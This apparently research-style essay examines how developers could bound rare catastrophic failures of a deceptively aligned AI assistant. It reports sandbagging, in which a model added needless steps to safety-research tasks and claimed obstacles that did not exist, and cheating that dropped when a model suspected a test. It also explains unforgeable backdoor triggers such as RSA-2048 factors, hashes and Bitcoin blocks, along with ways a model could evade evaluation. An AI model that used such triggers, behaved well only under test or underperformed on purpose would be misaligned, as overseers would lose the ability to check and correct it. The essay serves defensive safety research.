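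Training could create such a pattern where none existed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each met by one input in 10,000. Training makes each condition rarer, at one input in a million, but also makes the three always occur together. An estimator that still assumes independence would give a fall from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-18}$, while the true rate rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$.

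Overestimates cause a different kind of harm. The commenter's example was a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never gives real ones. An estimator that doesn't capture the model's ability to tell the two apart overestimates the risk, and training then penalises the fiction.

Merely choosing between models by their estimates also exploits the estimator's errors. Suppose developers train 1,000 equally risky models, and the estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The lowest estimate will typically be more than 1,000 times too low, so if the developers pick that model and quote its estimate as a bound, they will understate its risk by that factor.

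Christiano has a related worry that, in ordinary training, developers who build environments that penalise bad behaviour may get models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. ARC proposes to base the estimate on the model's structure, and to follow that structure as training builds it. Winer therefore lists an adversarially robust estimator, one that holds up when something is optimising against it, as part of the plan. Hubinger proposes to prevent bad models from arising, so that the overseer doesn't have to cope with one. If an old version of the model that developers trust can still oversee the current one, it can search the saved versions to find where the bad behaviour began. Developers then retrain from just before that point.

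Developers can also check the estimate against a measure that was not used in training. For example, they could train against a mechanistic estimate and use an importance sampler only for checking. If the mechanistic estimate falls from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-15}$ and the sampler's estimate falls only to $10^{-10}$, much of the improvement is suspect, although the sampler may be the one in error. They can also hold out a distribution, by training on documents with randomised details and testing on text from an instructed generator, or hold out a slower, more careful detector. For behaviour with a rate of around $10^{-5}$, they can count failures before and after training and see whether the count falls with the estimate.

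These checks lose their value with use, because developers who retrain every time a reserved estimator gives a bad result, and stop when it gives a good one, are training against it too. The reserved tools are also more useful if they have different weaknesses, since two estimators that both assume independence would both give the $10^{-18}$ in the example above.

### Doubts about the search and the signal

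Matolcsi sees promise in using the estimate as a training signal, because a better form of adversarial training would be valuable even if nobody could interpret the numbers as real probabilities. His objections are to ARC's ambitious version of the plan. (ARC itself points readers to them, in the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.)

He thinks the adversary's job may be very hard. The adversary has to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and predict that the model might misbehave on it without being able to identify any input that would cause this. The example with three details doesn't show this difficulty, because it starts from a template that already has the right blanks. If the template lacks one of them, every estimate is zero and the estimates can't guide the search.

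The other difficulty, Matolcsi argues, is that the training signal must be very reliable, or training will exploit its errors, and it may be too weak when the trigger is nearly absent from the distribution. He expects that an astronomically small estimate would be indistinguishable from noise and leave the model's plan intact. Taking the logarithm solves the problem of scale, but the estimator would still have to separate a tiny real probability from its own errors. An ARC researcher who replied to him found this objection among the most compelling, though he said that Christiano still expected to resolve it.

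A commenter on ARC's post was worried because the estimates must be very good, an accurate estimate requires understanding the input, and the method is purely algorithmic, with no help from the flexible intelligence of people or language models. The commenter thought the plan was fairly unlikely to work but not impossible, since gradient descent is also purely algorithmic and produced the model's understanding. ARC agreed that it was "overall not that likely" that everything would work out as hoped, and added that it was open to learning some things empirically and putting an "algorithmic cherry on top" to produce the estimate.

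Matolcsi also thinks that experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. For instance, the adversary could rewrite the instructions for a text generator, and importance sampling could estimate the failure rate. Developers could then compare this method with ordinary adversarial training on triggers they had planted themselves. The experiment would show whether training on distributions removes failures that a search for single inputs misses, and it would not require an accurate failure rate or any value of $\kappa$.

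## Rare inputs that the wider distribution still misses

Developers can plant a trigger only if they can think of it and produce it. The inputs that most threaten the engineering assistant may include some that nobody has thought of and some that nobody can produce. Adding more kinds of input to the evaluation distribution does little to cover them.

### Inputs that are easy to check and infeasible to produce

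The hardest case Matolcsi raises for ARC is an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048 and then attempts a coup. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but no known method can find the pair on existing computers.

The factors are a useful signal for a deceptively aligned model because testers cannot forge them. About $10^{305}$ primes have the right size, so a document with a random prime of that size contains a correct factor about once in $10^{305}$ draws. If the factors became public and appeared in a millionth of the assistant's requests, $\kappa$ would have to be about $10^{299}$. Increasing the share of test documents with random primes from a millionth to a half would reduce $\kappa$ by fewer than six of those 299 orders of magnitude.

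An exact check also undermines ARC's argument that a deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for real use and give itself away. The model can misjudge general signs of real use, but it won't accept the wrong factors if it multiplies them in a code tool.

No one is publicly known to have factored RSA-2048. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI laboratory had broken it, but Business Standard's *Explained* pointed out that no laboratory had demonstrated this. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026) reports that no government, company or research team had announced a break by 5 December. Smaller numbers from the same series have been factored. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 in September using about 4,900 GPU-days. An Anthropic engineer factored the slightly larger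 RSA-896 the same month with help from Claude, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). By the usual running-time formula for Lu's algorithm, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes very roughly $10^{11}$ times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

A model could still reasonably expect the factors to appear one day. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* describes an estimate that a quantum computer with 22,593 qubits of a particular type could find them in 3.14 days. Nobody has built such a machine, but a model could wait until someone does.

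Hash values give similar triggers. An attacker could choose a long random password and give the model only its 256-bit hash, so that studying the weights would reveal at most the hash, not the password. A tester's guess would match the hash with a probability of about $10^{-77}$. Bitcoin block hashes could also serve as triggers tied to a date. Each begins with a long run of zeros and takes the network more than $10^{23}$ attempts to find, and a new block appears about every ten minutes. An attacker who wanted a model to activate in 2032 could make the trigger a valid chain of blocks up to that year, which no tester would have the computing power to fabricate.

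The best reply is to define the distribution by the condition itself, as in Hilton's hash example. For Christiano's case, the distribution would consist of ordinary requests that also contain two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. The estimator must carry the fact about the product through the network's layers and detect that the model's check calculates the same product, however the network does the multiplication. The check then passes with probability 1, and the estimated failure rate is close to 1. An estimator that treated the result of the check as an independent random number would put the rate near zero, the same mistake as in Read's scrambling example.

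No existing estimator can do this for a trained model. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need more sophisticated methods, but he knew of no proposed solution. Developers could work through a list of famous puzzles, but the model might have picked one that isn't on the list.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can add a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for behaviour the trainer chooses, to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the original and altered classifiers cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Red teams limited to queries would therefore miss the backdoor, and sampling would give the same failure rate for both classifiers.

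A stronger result has been proved for certain training methods. The backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data, and the attacker needs to control only the random numbers that training uses.

These theorems matter for the assistant if its developers buy a model from someone else or let an untrustworthy AI system run part of the training. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer lists sabotage of a newer model's training among the catastrophes whose probability developers should estimate.

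*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the most common way of planting backdoors cannot produce such a strong one. In this method, the attacker adds labelled examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without. Any training procedure that installs the trigger rule from these examples also learns the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the attacker used a simple secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

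The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, though, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply them. Even a defender who knows the rule may be unable to produce an input that satisfies it. For example, a defender who discovered that the assistant compares a product with RSA-2048 would still not have the factors. But the defender could define a distribution by that rule, or remove the part of the network that acts on it. Hilton describes the second option in his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, where he hopes white-box methods will find the branch that leads to the catastrophe so that developers can cut it off.

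### Situations the model foresees and the testers don't

The Alignment Research Center accepts that its ideas for widening the distribution can miss a deceptive model that is waiting for an input the testers don't know about. In ARC's examples, the model waits for the solution to a puzzle it expects somebody to solve, or for a future situation it predicts from "arcane sociological principles". Testers who don't share that prediction have no reason to include the situation.

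Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt next year and that its customers will then send urgent redesigns with no time for review. It plans to sabotage those designs. If its forecast is well calibrated, this plan alone uses up the 1% chance of catastrophe that the developers accepted for a billion requests. The developers won't detect the plan if none of their test inputs involve a bankrupt supplier.

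ARC replies, as it does for Matolcsi's correlations, that the estimate should include whatever the model knows about its inputs. This again raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.

ARC usually illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI called SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its training rewards it when the diamond appears safe, so it may learn to accept, or even cause, tampering with the sensors. Developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. ARC looked for training methods that would generalise correctly to such cases and concluded that they would not always do so. Estimating small probabilities might get around the lack of examples, because even a skilled thief might get caught once in a trillion attempts. Developers could then train SmartVault to lower the estimated probability of detectable tampering.

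The same approach could work for the bankrupt supplier if the assistant sometimes mistakes another company's troubles for the ones it is waiting for, because the test might include such a company even though nobody had thought of the supplier. It would not work if the assistant recognised the supplier with certainty, for example from a contract number that testers couldn't guess.

Testers can also overlook a feature of ordinary requests. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a commentary from thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own report of a recent case. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model added unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The company's monitors did not flag this as misalignment. OpenAI built a test with matched tasks only after this. The model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring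 items when a task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model might treat these tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Whatever the cause, people noticed the failure because they ran many such tasks. If the feature had appeared in one request in a billion, nobody would have had enough cases to see a pattern.

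### Inputs outside the format of the test

The test's format gives some inputs a probability of zero. If no test session runs longer than 50 turns, the test contains no 51-turn history on any subject. Suppose one request in a thousand has a history longer than 50 turns. Then $\beta$, the share of deployment that the test doesn't cover, is $10^{-3}$, and a billion requests could bring a million failures even if the assistant never failed on a shorter history.

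Harm can build up gradually over a long interaction. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, summarises Anthropic's advice that single-prompt tests can miss this, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI says it is still expanding its coverage of longer interactions and of other harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

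A saved copy of the web reproduces only what pages contained on the day of the test, so it misses any page an attacker writes after studying how the released model behaves. Testing on the live web covers more but can harm real systems. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of its evaluations with internet access after several incidents of its own. That protects outsiders, but the tests then leave out whatever live pages would have contained.

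When the assistant works with other AI agents, their messages depend on what it has already said to them, so testers need a model of how each agent responds. A list of typical messages would leave out most of the exchange. If another company updates its agent every week, the test can be out of date before anyone has analysed the results.

Capping the ratio at each turn works only for short sessions, because the caps multiply across turns, as they do across tokens. With a cap of 1.2 per turn, $\kappa$ is about 6 after 10 turns but about 80 million after 100.

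A more dependable approach is to restrict deployment to the test's format. Software can end a session after 50 turns, disable any tool that the test lacked and reject file types that the test never included. Inputs outside the format then never reach the model, so they add nothing to $\beta$. This makes the assistant less useful, especially for long projects. If a new session starts from the assistant's summary of the last one, the summary can carry information between sessions, so it needs testing too. A page in a permitted format can still contain something that no test page contained.

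### Test inputs that the model recognises

A model may be able to tell that the rare situations developers add to a test are staged. If so, the test still doesn't cover the real ones.

Christiano wrote in August 2026 that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them. He worries about a model whose goal is to be deployed as widely as possible, because it would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reward that goal instead of correcting it, while making the model more capable.

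Measurements show that models are recognizing tests more often. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi). *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that the internal ability to distinguish tests from use grew with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. An environment that looks realistic to one generation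 of models can look artificial to the next, so developers have to measure the mismatch again for every model.

A safety bound may not hold if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which one extra line, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and took only a few days, and peralice changed the post's original title, which had called the model very paranoid, after a reader raised doubts in a comment.

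Other measurements point the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to figures in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

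Google DeepMind found something similar with Gemini. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and it took more unethical actions when it read the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated them in its written reasoning as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety.

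A bound is unsafe if it underestimates bad behaviour, and a model that behaves worse in tests causes an overestimate. Hsu and Arnesen's result is therefore mildly reassuring about ordinary carelessness. It provides little evidence about a deceptively aligned model, which would have every reason to guess the purpose of a test correctly and pass. Their test cases also matched real ones only approximately. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes how often awareness affects a choice, but not how much it changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

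Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so $\kappa$ may rise more than their comments suggest. Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, so at least 16% of runs passed without comment. If the models took all of these runs for real use, and the runs were otherwise typical, $\kappa$ would rise only about sixfold. It would rise further if the models silently recognised some of them as tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case in which Claude Mythos acted on its awareness of being tested and left no trace of it in its written reasoning.

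A careful deceptive model might also behave well whenever it has any doubt, and misbehave only when it has positive evidence of real use. Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss this as *deployment awareness* in *Plan B for Alignment*. A test can expose such a model only if it convinces the model that the situation is real, rather than merely avoiding suspicion, and there may be no test that does this.

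Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, which brings the deployment distribution closer to the evaluation distribution. If 99% of real requests contained signs of a test that the model could not distinguish from genuine ones, up to 1% of deployment would still look plainly real. $\beta$ could then be as high as $10^{-2}$, a billion times the assistant's target. The measure might discourage a cautious model, but it cannot supply the bound. Ivanov, who builds tests for scheming, considers it acceptable if models suspect tests during real use as a by-product, provided that they can't tell the two apart. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model that wrongly guesses what a supposed test measures may do worse on a real task.

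### Following the model through training

If developers could read every trigger directly from the weights, it would matter much less whether tests could produce those triggers. ARC doesn't rely on this because most cryptographers believe *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This means scrambling a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original.

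An assistant that fails only on a password nobody can guess could be obfuscated so that no efficient analysis of its weights would distinguish it from an assistant that never fails. Any practical estimator would give nearly the same failure rate for both, even if an attacker was about to send the password to the first. Winer raises this possibility because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, but nobody has shown that ordinary training obfuscates weights this thoroughly.

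The method ARC hopes for would instead record new structure at each training step, before anything could hide it. A check for RSA-2048 would probably not appear all at once. Training might first improve the model's multiplication, then make it compare the product with a stored number, then make a match trigger a harmful plan. If the method recorded each of these changes as it happened, later scrambling wouldn't erase the record.

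Recording each part of the network separately isn't enough. Winer points out that a single neuron can't be deceptive, so analysing a model one neuron at a time would miss deception, which lies in how the neurons interact. He wants to break the model into pieces that are simple and unable to "conspire", and one way to make this precise is to require that the pieces are independent.

A trigger can enter the weights only through the training data, the random numbers, the training code or a direct edit. A complete log of training therefore contains it in some form, but developers may not be able to recognise it. In the stronger theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, the tampered random numbers look just like genuine ones. To rule out tampering, developers would need to know how the numbers were generated. They could, for example, derive them from a public source whose output no attacker could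 choose.

The model may also choose its trigger after training has finished. An assistant with harmful aims, knowledge of cryptography and the ability to plan could decide during a long task to wait for the factors of RSA-2048 before causing harm. The training record would contain those aims and abilities but no check for the factors. To cover this case, the estimate would have to include the probability that the assistant's aims lead to such a plan, which is much harder to calculate than the probability that an existing check succeeds.

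### Checks that can reveal a miss

Developers can test the whole procedure on models that they know will fail. One team trains copies of the assistant to misbehave on particular triggers, and another team builds the wide distribution and estimates each copy's failure rate without knowing the triggers. Some copies should have no planted failure, so that a procedure that always raises an alarm cannot pass. The planted behaviour can be harmless, such as the fixed hostile phrase that Kaneko trained models to output.

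After the second team reports its estimates, the first team reveals the triggers and both teams calculate $w$, the probability of each trigger under the evaluation distribution. This shows what caused a miss. If $w$ is zero, the distribution never included the trigger. If $w$ is $10^{-12}$ and the estimate is $10^{-20}$, the distribution included the trigger but the estimator was wrong.

If the procedure finds all of 20 planted failures, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of failures of the same kind. Getting this figure below 1% takes about 300 copies. By Kaneko's theorem, if the first team plants its triggers only through labelled examples, a defender with enough labelled examples can always reconstruct the rules. Finding these triggers therefore does not show that the procedure would find a rule that someone wrote into the weights by another route.

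The first team can plant something closer to Christiano's case. It could train a copy on many documents that each name a large number, and make the copy misbehave whenever a document also contains that number's factors. Then it could multiply two new primes, give the second team only the product, and keep the primes to verify the answer. The second team would know the condition but have no way to produce an input that meets it, so the experiment would test the estimator required for a distribution defined by a condition. This would still be easier than the real problem, in which developers aren't told the condition.

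For $\kappa$, developers can compare new deployment requests with inputs from the test. They train a classifier on equal numbers of both to estimate the probability $c(x)$ that an input came from deployment. If the classifier is accurate, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

If the developers assumed a $\kappa$ of 100, every input with $c(x)$ above about 0.99 exceeds it. The share of fresh requests above this level is an estimate of $\beta$. One such request in a million would suggest a $\beta$ of about $10^{-6}$, which is a hundred thousand times the assistant's target.

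A simpler version needs no classifier. Suppose a file type appears in 500 of a million recent requests and in none of a million test inputs. Its probability in the test is below $3 \times 10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence, so it is at least about 170 times as common in deployment as in the test, and a $\kappa$ of 100 is too small. The developers can add the file type to the test and repeat the comparison on the next batch of requests.

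This check can refute a value of $\kappa$ but cannot confirm one. A classifier treats similar requests alike, so it can miss a single exact string that has become far more common. It also can't measure a ratio of a million without several million test inputs to compare against. If a subtle sign of testing changes the assistant's behavior but the classifier doesn't use that sign, the classifier will miss this difference between the two sets of inputs.

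Comparing behaviour in tests and in real use can expose some of these cases, as Hsu and Arnesen's comparison did, and OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. Such comparisons work only for behaviour common enough to count in both settings.

No check of this sort can establish that no triggers remain. The first team planted only failures it thought of, and the logs contain only past requests. An assistant might fail only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which somebody might publish in 2035. Every log before then could be consistent with the assumed $\kappa$, and every planted failure could have been found, without revealing that trigger.
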